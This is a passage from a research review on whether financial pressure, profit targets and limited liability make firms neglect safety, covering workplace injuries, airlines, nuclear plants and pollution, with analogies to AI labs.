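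But their finding on debt also rests on a doubtful assumption. More debt went with more violations until they adjusted for differences between plants, and then it went with fewer. Their random-effects model assumes that a plant's hidden characteristics are unrelated to its owner's debt. Yet Golbe and Filer conclude from the reversal that plants prone to violations tend to belong to indebted firms. If that's true, the assumption is false. They also found that indebted firms were more likely to be fined, which fits badly with the idea that their plants were safer. Cohn and Wardlaw have stronger evidence on debt because they compare each workplace with itself, so they don't need to assume that hidden characteristics are unrelated to debt.

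### When lenders gain control

Many loan contracts contain covenants, which are promises to keep some financial measure above a fixed level, such as net worth above $100 million. If a firm breaks the promise, the lender can demand early repayment and use that threat to raise the interest rate or press for cuts. A firm with a net worth of $99 million is in almost the same condition as one with $101 million, but only the first has given its lender this power. Comparing firms just above and just below the line is therefore close to an experiment.

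Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar (2023), in *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety*, applied this idea to 2,049 American firms between 2000 and 2017. OSHA enforcement actions, which they call "accidents", rose by 22% over the four quarters after a firm breached a debt covenant. Among firms within 20% of the covenant threshold, the increase was 25%. The average firm had 0.31 enforcement actions in four quarters, so the increase amounts to about one more for every 14 firms in breach.

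Chatterjee and colleagues also report that fines rose by 83%, but their estimated coefficient, a 0.144 increase in the logarithm of fines, would normally mean a rise of about 15%. Percentage changes are difficult to estimate when most firms pay no fine in a given year, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

Enforcement actions can also rise without any change in safety. OSHA often inspects a plant because a worker has complained, and workers may complain more when their colleagues lose their jobs. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore repeated the test with injury rates, which were available only until 2011, and found that they also rose after a breach. They cite Falato and Liang (2016), who found that firms cut about 10% of their jobs in the year after a breach. Injuries might rise because the remaining workers have more to do, even if the firm spends just as much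 on training and equipment.

The effect was clear at firms with no credit rating or a lot of debt, but not at other firms. It was also unclear at the most unionised firms. These comparisons are only suggestive, since an effect can be harder to detect in a smaller group without being any weaker. The results count against the hope that pressure from lenders makes a firm better run in every respect. Lenders want to be repaid and may not know or care which costs managers cut to repay them.

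### Tax rises and tax cuts

Tax changes let researchers compare the effects of losing money with those of gaining it. American states set their own corporate taxes, and a company pays them where it does business, wherever its headquarters are. A change in one state's rate therefore affects a company's plant there but not its plant in the next state. *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (2018) examines 13 tax rises and 20 tax cuts between 2002 and 2011.

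In theory, a higher tax could raise or lower injuries. It leaves a firm with less money for safety, but it also makes risky projects less attractive, because the state takes part of the gains and bears little of the losses. Injuries rose by about 6% in the year after a tax rise, compared with workplaces in states where the tax didn't change. The increase was 9.4% compared with workplaces in counties just across the state border, where the local economy should be similar. Injuries also rose relative to those at other plants of the same firm. Tax cuts had no matching effect, although they were slightly larger on average (1.05 percentage points, against 0.8 for the rises).

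A 6% increase in injuries is surprisingly large for such a small tax increase. For a firm whose taxable profit equals 10% of its assets, a rise of 0.8 percentage points costs 0.08% of its assets a year. If cash mattered as much as it did in the 2004 tax holiday, a loss of that size would raise injuries by only about 0.05%, less than a hundredth of the reported effect. A shortage of cash is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Managers may have been trying to make up for the lost profit to meet a target, or something else may have changed in the states that raised taxes. Alcohol consumption and car accidents did not rise with the taxes, which is some evidence against a general increase in stress.

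The difference between tax rises and tax cuts matters for AI labs because a lab that loses funding may later get it back. On a pessimistic reading, losing money makes workplaces more dangerous and new money does not make them safer, so each bad year does lasting damage. This reading has some support, since *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* finds little sign that injuries came back down in the two years after they first rose.

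However, the 13 tax rises took place in 10 states and the 20 cuts in 12 others, so the comparison is between firms that lost money and different firms that gained it. A firm that already buys every precaution it considers worthwhile has no reason to buy more after a tax cut, but a tax rise might force it to give some up. If that explains the difference, safety could still recover fully once firms got the lost money back.

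The tax holiday and the oil boom are better evidence on this point, because some of that money went to firms with heavy debts, and their injuries fell. So new money probably does help a firm that was short of it. None of these studies follows the same firms into a shortage and out again, so they can't show how long a recovery takes. A lab that had let its safety researchers go would need time to hire and train new ones, even if it had plenty of money.

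### Pressure without poverty

Firms can neglect safety even when they are not short of money. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared injury rates at firms that missed analysts' profit forecasts, only just met them, or beat them easily. Injury rates were highest at the firms that only just met their forecasts. If a shortage of money were the main cause of injuries, the rates should have been highest at the firms that missed their forecasts.

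The likely reason is that some of these firms succeeded by cutting costs or making people work harder. Chatterjee and colleagues cite a survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in which a large proportion of managers admitted to cutting maintenance and training to meet profit targets. The tax results also fit this explanation. After a tax rise, injuries rose significantly at firms that met their forecasts or beat them by up to two cents a share, but not at firms that missed their forecasts or beat them by more than two cents.

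*Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* summarises a study by Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2017), which found that injury rates fell significantly after private equity firms bought companies. Such buyouts usually add a lot of debt, so the earlier results suggest that injuries should have risen. Cohn and colleagues argue that private ownership freed managers from pressure for short-term results. If they are right, the benefit outweighed any harm from the debt.

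This supports the behavioural theory that managers care most about their targets, and suggests that the danger is greatest when a target is just within reach. Even a very profitable lab could therefore have a reason to shorten testing in the last weeks of a quarter if analysts publish forecasts of its profits.

Unions seem to offer some protection. Injuries rose significantly after a tax rise in industries where few workers belonged to a union, but not in heavily unionised ones. Golbe and Filer also found fewer serious violations at unionised firms, although this result became much weaker when they left out inspections that followed a complaint. Unionised workers can see a cut in safety as it happens and have some power to resist it. An AI lab's own researchers are in the best position to notice such a cut, but they may have less power to stop it.

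### Whether safe firms last longer

If injuries were expensive enough for the firm, even a manager who didn't care about the workers would try to prevent them. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's injury rate was associated with a 6.1% lower market value the next year. From this they estimate that each injury costs the firm about $99,000, through higher wages for dangerous work, lost production and insurance. They advise treating the figure with caution, and they point out that bad management could cause both the injuries and the low value.

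*The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell, Parkinson, Veltri and colleagues, 2020) studied more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years and found that, in general, those that provided a safe workplace were less likely to survive. This is also a correlation, and it doesn't necessarily contradict Cohn and Wardlaw, who studied firms large enough to have public accounts and measured their value instead of their survival. But it is a reason not to rely on competition to remove careless firms. When a worker is hurt, the employer pays for at least part of the harm through wages and insurance. If those costs don't reliably put careless employers out of business, competition is even less likely to remove labs whose mistakes mostly hurt other people.

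### What injury rates leave out

Researchers count injuries partly because they can't see what firms spend on safety, which companies don't usually track. One exception, the drilling company Patterson-UTI, estimated that it spent $150 million on training and safety improvements between 2001 and 2010, about 7% of its income. At most firms, safety spending is mixed into the budgets for equipment and training, or takes the form of output the firm gives up by running its assembly line more slowly.

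An injury rate depends on both the precautions a firm takes and the danger of the work, so it is a better guide to whether safety spending is adequate than to how large it is. Suppose a factory keeps its safety budget the same but speeds up its assembly line, and injuries rise by 10%. The slower pace was a safety investment, so the factory has cut its investment in safety even though its accounts show no cut. A lab does much the same if it keeps all its safety staff but gives them half as long to test each model.

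Firms also fail to report some injuries. Chatterjee and colleagues note that Caskey and Ozel acknowledged some under-reporting and record-keeping errors in OSHA's survey. The older inspection records were worse. Lost-workday data were missing for 26% of the inspections Golbe and Filer studied and were zero for another 62%, which is one reason they counted violations instead.

Under-reporting has little effect on these comparisons if the share of injuries that goes unreported stays constant. If a plant always hides one injury in five, a 10% increase in real injuries still appears as a 10% increase. Under-reporting distorts the comparisons more if firms hide a larger share of injuries when money is short. For example, a plant might have 40 injuries in a good year and report 80% of them, or 32. If it has 44 in a bad year but reports only 70%, or about 31, its records show a small fall even though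 real injuries rose by 10%.

Serious injuries are harder to hide, so they are a useful check. Cohn and Wardlaw's link between debt and injuries holds for injuries that kept people off work. Their results from the three cash events are less consistent for these injuries, and the credit freeze had no detectable effect on them. This could be because serious injuries are rarer, which leaves less data, or because the effect is mostly on minor injuries.

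Even a perfect count of injuries would be a poor measure of the risk of a disaster. Sprains, strains and tears made up 38% of American workplace injuries in 2012, while fires and explosions caused only 0.23%. If injuries from fires and explosions doubled, the total would rise by less than a quarter of 1%, too little for any of these studies to detect. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. An AI lab could similarly have fewer everyday failures each year while its risk of a catastrophe grew.

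## Do airlines and nuclear plants become less safe when money is tight?

An accident at an airline or a nuclear plant can kill many people outside the firm, while a factory accident usually hurts one or two of the firm's own workers. That makes airlines and nuclear plants a closer match for the disasters people fear from AI. The evidence from them is mixed. Smaller American airlines had more accidents after unprofitable years, but a later study found that the risk was highest at airlines close to their profit targets. American nuclear plants did not become visibly less safe when new owners had more to gain from pushing them to produce more.

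### Thin margins at smaller airlines

Rose studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Rose measured profitability by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating expenses but before interest and tax, and defined an accident as any event that killed or seriously injured someone or substantially damaged the aircraft. The average airline had 1.35 accidents a year, including a fatal one about every six years.

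Rose compared each year's accidents with the previous year's profit margin, in case accidents were causing the low profits. She also adjusted for the number and length of flights, experience, foreign routes, flying in Alaska and changes that affected the whole industry. Airlines with a profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4% fewer accidents. At the rates of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The uncertainty range is wide, from about 14% fewer accidents to slightly more.

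The link became stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average, so permanent differences in management can't explain it. The link also seemed to depend on the airline's size. The accident figures in the table below come from comparing each airline with itself. "Incidents" are hazards that caused no serious injury or damage, and 26 of the airlines had them between 1981 and 1986.

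| Airline size (departures a year) | Accidents, if margin rises 7.6 points | Reported incidents, if margin rises 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Small (under 75,000) | 19% fewer | 4–8% fewer |
| Medium (75,000–225,000) | 13% fewer | 2–3% fewer |
| Large (over 225,000) | 5% fewer, which could be chance | About 1% more |

The differences between the accident figures could be due to chance, but those between the incident figures are too large for that. Rose suggests that the largest airlines can raise money more easily, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airline safety, leaves them less freedom to skimp on safety. They also fly so often that their accident records are a better measure of their real risk. Even the "small" airlines in the study were large for the industry, because the study excluded commuter airlines.

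Small airlines reported more incidents after years in which they had more working capital (short-term assets minus short-term debts), which fits badly with the idea that a shortage of cash alone makes airlines less safe. Rose found this result difficult to interpret and concluded that the data could not show whether scarce money, limited liability or reputation explained the link between profits and safety. The study is therefore better evidence that profits affect safety than of why they do.

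Airlines' maintenance spending was a poor guide to their safety. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1988), a report by the auditing office of the US Congress, cites an earlier finding by Rose that airlines spending more on maintenance per mile had more accidents. Older aircraft need more maintenance, so high spending may indicate greater danger. A lab with a large safety budget may likewise have more dangerous models.

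### More accidents near the target

Peter Madsen, of Brigham Young University, studied 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007, a period with 915 accidents. Accidents were most likely when an airline's financial performance was very close to its goal, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*. An accident became 7% less likely for every 10% that performance was above or below the goal. Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 less serious incidents.

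Madsen's study draws on the behavioural theory of the firm, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012). An airline slightly short of its target might reach it by putting off some training or repairs. One far short can't close the gap that way, and one far ahead doesn't need to. If poverty were what made airlines unsafe, those furthest below their targets should have had the most accidents. Madsen doubts that managers consciously decide to cut safety, and told BYU News that people take risks to reach a goal without realising it. Caskey and Ozel's similar result for workplace injuries makes the explanation based on targets more believable.

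### Can both findings be true?

Both studies imply that an airline is safer in a very good year. For very bad years, Rose's estimates imply more accidents than usual, while Madsen's imply fewer.

Both effects could exist at once and partly cancel out. Suppose an airline targets a 5% margin and Madsen's 10% means ten percentage points of margin. The table sets the number of accidents at the target to 100 and multiplies the two effects together.

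| Operating margin | Effect of the margin itself (Rose) | Effect of distance from target (Madsen) | Accidents, with both effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5% | 110 | 93 | 102 |
| 5% (on target) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 15% | 91 | 93 | 84 |

On these figures, a terrible year barely changes the airline's accident rate and an excellent year cuts it by 16%. The table shows that the findings are compatible, but it combines estimates from different decades, so it doesn't confirm the numbers.

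Another possibility is that Madsen's pattern produced Rose's result. Rose fitted a model in which accidents could only rise or only fall as profits grew. If accidents peak at the target, such a model will make profits appear to improve safety when most airlines are above their targets and to harm it when most are below. Madsen argues that this could also explain why earlier studies contradicted each other.

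Regulators may have changed the pattern too. According to GAO, by 1988 the FAA considered an airline's financial condition important in deciding whether to inspect it more closely. If it still did so during the years Madsen studied, airlines in deep financial trouble may have been safer because inspectors were watching them. Rose's data mostly come from an earlier period, so this would explain why only Rose found that bad years were dangerous. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

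A third explanation is that different people at the same airline react differently to bad results. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* describes a study of what airlines around the world did after an accident that destroyed an aircraft. Among airlines with good safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55%, and those with high profits by 29%. The researchers think the less profitable airlines were replacing models they considered unsafe, because another scandal could ruin them. But an airline that is short of money may also sell aircraft to raise cash, especially if a crash has driven passengers away.

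Greve, one of the researchers, points out that top managers make these decisions and know that an accident could destroy the company. People further down may cut costs without seeing the danger, according to INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious highly profitable ones*. Similarly, a struggling AI lab's board might delay a release that looks dangerous while team leaders, each told to save 10%, shorten the tests that would reveal such dangers.

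### Pressure on the whole industry

An airline's profits depend partly on how well its managers run it, so researchers have also looked at pressures that no single airline controls. Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines’ Safety Performance*, compared the monthly number of accidents and serious incidents at American airlines from 1990 to 2014 with fuel prices, interest rates and stock market volatility. Fuel makes up 20 to 30% of an airline's costs, and airlines can't easily pass higher fuel prices on to passengers.

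Three months after a 10% rise in fuel prices, accidents were 8 to 9% higher. There were typically five accidents a month, so this is about one extra every two months. Accidents also rose after increases in interest rates and volatility, which both make outside funding more expensive. Growth in industrial production made no clear difference.

Stamolampros then asked whether managers' decisions or employees' stress caused the increase. Violations of workplace safety rules, a sign of managers' decisions, rose with fuel prices and predicted accidents. Employee satisfaction, measured from online reviews, did not predict accidents. But the reviews covered only 80 months, compared with 286 for the violations, so the test was much more likely to detect an effect of managers' decisions than an effect of employees' stress.

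The fuel result is also fragile. It appears only with a delay of exactly three months, and the main model doesn't control for the season. If fuel prices tend to rise in spring and accidents in summer, the result could reflect seasonal patterns rather than financial pressure.

Yearly figures for the whole industry are more reassuring. Rose (1987), in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, found no link between the industry's average profits and its accidents. After the US government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, competition increased, but the number of accidents fell to about 30% below its earlier trend. Better aircraft, navigation and pilot training had been cutting accidents for decades, which can hide a modest effect of money. However, Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, had more years of data and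 found that accidents per departure had increased since 1978. They also found more accidents when profits were lower.

An AI lab could also become safer during a downturn if better safety methods became available at the same time. Its safety record would then improve even if the lack of money had slowed the improvement.

### Nuclear plants with more to gain

Nuclear power lets us test the effect of a stronger profit motive. Until the late 1990s, American utilities ran their reactors while regulators set their prices to cover their costs. Benson (2019) explains in *Unbundling the Atom* that a firm regulated this way can profit from the capital it has invested, however inefficiently it operates. Then utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that charged market prices for electricity. These companies kept any money they saved, and some policymakers feared that they would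 spend less on safety.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that stayed with regulated utilities. Safety improved at the sold reactors, which had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and exposed their workers to less radiation. Their output also rose by about 10 percentage points, which *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (Karney, 2019) confirmed with more years of data. A reactor that runs for more hours has more chances to go wrong, so even an unchanged number of mishaps would have been an improvement.

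The probable reason is that a reactor costs a lot to build but little to run, so its owner loses a great deal of money when it stops. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour and spends $10 to produce it. Each day offline costs the owner $720,000, or about $22 million a month, before any repairs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors at every plant and can order an unsafe one to shut down. An owner who skips maintenance therefore risks losing far more than the maintenance would have cost. In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) stresses that this incentive depends on a strong regulator and might fail if the rules became looser.

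An airline has less to lose from a single accident than a reactor's owner does, because the rest of its fleet can keep flying. Stamolampros cites a 1988 study by Borenstein and Zimmerman, in which a crash cost the airline's shareholders an average of 1% of their investment, or $4.5 million. This difference may be why the pursuit of profit seems to support safety better at a reactor than at an airline. An AI lab would be in a similar position to the reactor's owner if a regulator could take its main model off the market after a safety failure. Without such a regulator, the lab might lose little from a near miss.

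The improvement in nuclear safety may not be real. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered problems in the data and methods, then repeated the analysis for unplanned emergency shutdowns. The improvement became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. It is safer to conclude only that the sales did no visible harm, because with so few mishaps, a small amount of harm could have gone unnoticed.

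The new owners were also not short of money. Hausman notes that their plants had earned very large operating profits. They therefore resemble a lab earning capability rents more than one whose funding has run out. Hausman warns that the owner of a plant about to close might skip repairs, because it would have no future profits to protect. A lab that expects to shut down its model business within a year would have the same reason to neglect safety.

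The threat of a shutdown doesn't always make a company keep its plants safe. Northeast Utilities, a price-regulated company, spent a decade cutting costs at its nuclear plants. In 1996 the NRC refused to let its three Millstone reactors in Connecticut run until the company fixed them, and the company later had to auction its power stations. MacAvoy and Rosenthal, who wrote a book about the case, ask whether managers took the risk because their pay depended on containing costs. Nuclear Engineering International quotes a denial that cost-cutting was the cause, and reports that the new head of the nuclear business blamed poor leadership. If cost-cutting did play a part, managers risked the company's future for savings that were small compared with what it lost.

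### Inspecting airlines in financial trouble

Regulators could use these findings to decide which firms to inspect. In 1984 the FAA carried out a special nationwide airline inspection, and a study it sponsored found that airlines' results were related to their finances. Rose criticised that study for ignoring other differences between airlines. The FAA nevertheless listed financial problems among the warning signs of poor compliance, along with rapid expansion, heavy use of outside contractors and high turnover of key staff. GAO recommended using such signs to choose which airlines to inspect most intensively, but not to rank airlines by safety.

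The FAA often lacked the financial data to do this. Of the 303 airlines in the 1984 inspection, only 59 had usable financial records for the right period. Many commuter airlines didn't have to submit any. If the link between money and safety is strongest at smaller airlines, the FAA knew least about the airlines whose finances mattered most. A panel also found defects in more than 40% of the 1984 inspection reports.

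GAO gives no evidence on whether closer inspection of struggling airlines prevented accidents. The effect would be hard to measure even with good data. More inspections uncover more violations, which makes the inspected airlines look less safe. If the inspections do prevent accidents, struggling airlines will look as safe as the rest, and a researcher may conclude that financial trouble doesn't affect safety.

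Researchers also disagree about where inspectors should go. Rose's results suggest focusing on smaller airlines with low profits. Madsen suggested focusing on airlines close to their financial goals, which might include healthy companies that the FAA would otherwise leave alone. Stamolampros would increase inspections at every airline when fuel prices rise, and would require them all to partly insure themselves against such rises. An AI regulator could combine these approaches by inspecting labs when funding becomes scarce and just before a launch or a profit report.

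A badly chosen metric can make safety worse. The US Department of Transportation considered making airlines publish how often mechanical problems delayed their flights. According to GAO, it decided against this partly because airlines might have taken off without fixing the problems. If a regulator or investors judged a lab by how often safety tests delayed its releases, the lab would have a similar reason to ignore the results.

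### Too few accidents to count

Serious accidents are so rare that even a real difference between airlines is hard to detect. Suppose a researcher splits airlines into equal-sized rich and poor groups, and the rich group really does have 7.4% fewer accidents. The researcher would need about 2,650 accidents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Rose's entire sample contained roughly 980 accidents over 30 years.

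GAO reported in 1988 that studies were evenly split on whether airlines' finances were linked to their safety or maintenance. This split is weak evidence that no link exists, because the effect is probably too small for a small study to detect. Rose found that even a larger sample gave inconclusive results when it was divided into separate periods.

Researchers can get more data by counting less serious events. In Rose's data, incidents were about 29 times as common as accidents. But airlines have more freedom to decide what to report as an incident, and the two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Rose found that international flights had a 35% higher risk of an accident than domestic ones, but only 1 to 5% of the expected number of incidents. The most likely explanation is that many incidents abroad were never reported to the FAA.

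Reporting can also change over time. Reported near-collisions in the air rose from 475 in 1983 to 857 in 1987, and an FAA official told GAO that new reporting procedures were an important reason. AI labs will face the same problem if they start to publish their near misses. A rise might mean that their models have become more dangerous or that the labs have started looking harder. A lab that has cut its monitoring to save money could report fewer near misses.

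Researchers have no major nuclear accidents to compare, so Hausman had to assume that plants with more fires and unplanned power changes are also more likely to have one. That is plausible when the same worn parts or careless staff cause both, but less so when a major accident requires an unusual combination of failures, or when owners concentrate on faults that interrupt production and neglect emergency equipment they may never need.

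## What do firms do when the harm falls on outsiders?

A worker who thinks a factory is dangerous can quit or ask for higher pay, and a nervous passenger can choose another airline. A family downstream of a chemical plant has no such leverage, because it doesn't work for the plant or buy from it. Cohn and Deryugina (2018) point out in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills* that a community generally can't cut its ties with a polluting firm. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be in the same position, since many would never have used the lab's models. Pollution is therefore probably the closest industrial parallel to the AI risks that matter most. The evidence shows that firms pollute more when they run short of money, and also when the law makes them less likely to pay for the damage, even if they have as much cash as before.

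### Spills after a gain or loss of cash

People report about 30,000 spills of oil, chemicals and other substances in the US each year. Cohn and Deryugina matched the reports from 1990 to 2012 with the financial accounts of listed companies. The average company had one spill every nine years.

Cohn and Deryugina compared each company with itself over time and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow was associated with about 3% fewer spills the next year. This effect is tiny, because one standard deviation was 62% of a company's assets. But it may be an underestimate because, as with injuries, spending on prevention uses up cash. They therefore turned to the 2004 tax holiday and the credit freeze that began in 2007, two of the events Cohn and Wardlaw had used to study injuries.

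Spills changed little in the first year after either event. In the second and third years after the credit freeze began, companies with a lot of debt coming due had 0.025 to 0.036 more spills a year than similar companies. After the tax holiday, companies with foreign profits had about 0.03 fewer. Cohn and Deryugina describe these as changes of 23 to 33% from the average company's 0.11 spills a year. However, the companies with foreign profits had started with 0.25 spills a year, so their decrease was about 12%. The tax holiday result became smaller and statistically insignificant when each company's match had to come from the same industry, although it held up with less demanding controls.

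The causes of the spills help explain the delay. Spills due to operator error correlated with the same year's cash flow, while those due to equipment failure correlated with the previous year's. Overworked or badly trained staff can make mistakes almost immediately, but a neglected valve may take a year to fail. Similarly, a lab that dismissed the people who monitor misuse might see the results within weeks, but if it cut research into why models deceive users, the damage might not appear until a later model.

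Spills also rose when sales grew quickly. Cohn and Deryugina explain this with a model in which a firm divides its money between production, K, and spill prevention, M. It invests in both until

F′(K) = −P′(M)·S = 1 + C′(E)

The first term is what another dollar of production earns. The second is what another dollar of prevention saves, where P is the probability of a spill and S is its cost to the firm. The last is the cost of raising another dollar from outside. If production becomes more profitable, the firm invests more in it and has to raise more money, which makes each further dollar more expensive, so some prevention that used to be worth buying no longer is. A firm with enough cash of its own would not face this trade-off.

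Even a lab with excellent prospects and booming sales could therefore neglect safety because it has too little money to pursue all its opportunities. But a simpler possible explanation for the link between growth and spills is that a busier company handles more dangerous material.

### Less pollution where regulators are watching

Companies also release toxic waste deliberately, because dumping it is often cheaper than treating or recycling it. In *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, Xu and Kim (2022) studied toxic releases by listed American companies during three events that made money easier to raise. The first was the 2004 tax holiday, and the second was a rise in the value of companies' real estate, which they could borrow against. In the third, money flowed into mutual funds and temporarily pushed up some companies' share prices, which made it cheaper for those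 companies to raise money by selling new shares.

Xu and Kim found that toxic releases fell by 8 to 18% across the three events. Goetz (2018), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Responsibility*, found a similar fall after a change in American monetary policy made it easier for some firms to raise money. It is unlikely that something other than easier access to money reduced pollution in all these cases.

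Xu and Kim found that companies short of money moved pollution-control spending into areas that fail national air-quality standards and reduced it elsewhere. Regulators monitor plants more closely in areas that fail the standards, and penalties there are heavier. Small polluters, which regulators watch less closely, also reacted more strongly to a shortage of money than large ones.

The savings were small compared with the harm. Xu and Kim estimate that financial constraints led the average firm to cut $7.14 million a year from pollution control, and that each dollar cut cost society $60. This implies a social cost of $428 million a year for the average firm. Yet they put the total social cost for all firms over 25 years at only about $8 billion, which is just 19 times that amount and hard to reconcile with it. The size of the social loss is therefore uncertain, but even if each dollar cut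 cost society only $6, the cuts would have cost society far more than they saved firms.

### A change in liability without a loss of cash

Under a 1980 law known as Superfund, American polluters must pay to clean up the toxic sites they create, at an average cost of $43 million for the most serious sites. When a subsidiary couldn't pay, courts in some parts of the country held its parent company liable if the parent had been able to control it. In 1998 the Supreme Court narrowed this rule in *United States v. Bestfoods*, making a parent liable as an operator only if it had directly run the polluting facility.

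The decision changed little in areas where courts already followed a narrow rule, so Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used plants there as a comparison group. They could compare plants with the same parent company, and plants that used the same chemicals, between those areas and the areas where the rule changed.

Subsidiaries whose parents gained protection increased their ground pollution by 5 to 9% over the next five years. Their plants made 15 to 17% fewer pollution-reducing improvements to their production processes, while output and employment barely changed. A shortage of cash can't explain this, because the ruling cost the companies nothing, and the share prices of the most affected parents rose by about 1% around the court hearing.

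| Study | What changed | Effect on pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Cohn and Deryugina | Cash | About 12% fewer spills after a gain; roughly a quarter to a third more after a loss |
| Xu and Kim | Access to money | 8–18% lower toxic releases when money became easier to raise |
| Akey and Appel | Liability for clean-up | 5–9% more ground pollution when parents gained protection |

The effect sizes are not directly comparable, because the studies measure different kinds of pollution after shocks of different sizes. Losing cash also moves a firm closer to bankruptcy, so part of the effect on spills could come from limited liability. Cohn and Deryugina think it is unclear whether the tax holiday or the credit freeze changed that incentive. Protection from a subsidiary's debts is worth most to a parent when the subsidiary might fail. In Akey and Appel's study, pollution rose mainly at less solvent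 subsidiaries and at those whose parents were near financial distress or already faced environmental claims.

Bankruptcy often leaves the public to pay for the harm. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) claimed a total of $10.5 billion from Lyondell Chemical, Asarco and Chemtura, all of which filed for bankruptcy, and recovered only a fraction. Kelli Norfleet, a bankruptcy lawyer quoted in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland’s Water Reserve* (2026), says there is usually no money left for environmental costs.

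*Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling*, a working paper on oil and gas wells, finds that the probability of pollution peaks just before a firm files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, the American procedure for restructuring debts, and then drops sharply. If AI labs behaved the same way, the risk would be highest while a failing lab was still trying to avoid bankruptcy.

These results imply that a loan or a new funding round could restore safety work that a lab had cut for lack of money, but would do much less about harm that the lab never expected to pay for.

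### Moving money between kinds of safety

A rule that forces a firm to prevent one kind of harm may lead it to neglect another. *The Unseen Cost of Green Policies* (Effah, Qi and Zhang, 2024) compared American workplaces before and after three increases in environmental regulation, including California's 2013 limit on greenhouse gas emissions. Relative to unregulated firms, the regulated firms' violations of workplace safety rules rose by 31 to 91% of the average level. The regulated firms also reduced their safety staff. The increase in violations was larger at firms short of money, while large and listed companies complied without more violations.

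Effah and colleagues suggest that firms shifted money towards complying with the rules that carried heavier penalties. The maximum fine for a serious workplace safety violation was $16,131 in 2024, while the average environmental penalty in one database was over $1.6 million. Pollution also attracts more public attention than workplace injuries do.

New equipment is another likely cause. Environmental rules often force a plant to change how it works, and people make more mistakes when they do unfamiliar tasks. Among firms short of money, violations rose most at those that had also filed patents for cleaner technology, which suggests both causes matter. The working paper is marked very preliminary, and an increase of up to 91% looks too large next to the 5 to 10% effects common in studies of injuries. An increase of some size is easier to believe, because Xu and Kim found companies making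 a similar shift between regions.

A lab under financial pressure could do the same. If a regulator checked whether the lab's models help people make biological weapons, but not how well the lab guards its model files, the lab might move staff from security to biological testing. Its safety budget would stay the same and its test results would improve, but the risk of someone stealing the files would grow.

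### Insurance, bonds and protected funds

Governments have tried several ways to make firms pay for the harm they cause, but fines work badly when the firm can go bankrupt. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) reaches this conclusion about small firms that own underground fuel tanks, and argues that insurance can succeed where fines and safety mandates fail.

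Some of the best evidence that insurance can reduce harm comes from fuel tanks. Many American states run funds that pay for leaks. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) found that when one state closed its fund and owners had to use private insurers, costly leaks fell by more than 20%. There were more than 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years, which saved over $400 million. Private insurers gave owners a financial reason to replace or close tanks that were likely to leak.

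This worked because an insurer can learn a lot about a tank from its age and construction. A lab's testing is much harder to observe, so insuring labs could make them less careful, which is the effect Shavell warned of.

With a clean-up bond, a guarantor charges the firm a fee and promises to pay the government up to a fixed amount if the firm doesn't meet its obligations. A 2001 Texas law required all oil and gas operators to provide this kind of security when they renewed their licences in 2002 and early 2003. Many of these operators were tiny. A fifth had annual revenue below $27,000, while plugging a single well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000.

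Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that the law improved small firms' environmental records. Departing firms left 65% fewer abandoned wells per site, and violations of water-protection rules fell by about 25%. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases from a well, fell by 69%, or by 51% with neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison. The blowout figures are weaker evidence because Boomhower had only statewide counts and couldn't reliably link blowouts to individual firms.

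Some of the improvement came from firms leaving the industry. About 15% of operators left in the year the requirement took effect, compared with 9% the year before. Among the smallest fifth, the figure rose from 17% to 28%, while among the largest it stayed at 7%. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) explains that guarantors based their prices partly on safety records, and that the small drillers with the worst records left. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

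Large drillers' violations barely changed, presumably because these firms could already pay for the damage they might cause. Even the largest AI lab is more like a small driller, because a catastrophe could cause far more damage than the lab could pay for. Requiring labs to post bonds might therefore change little unless the bonds were so large that they drove every lab out of business.

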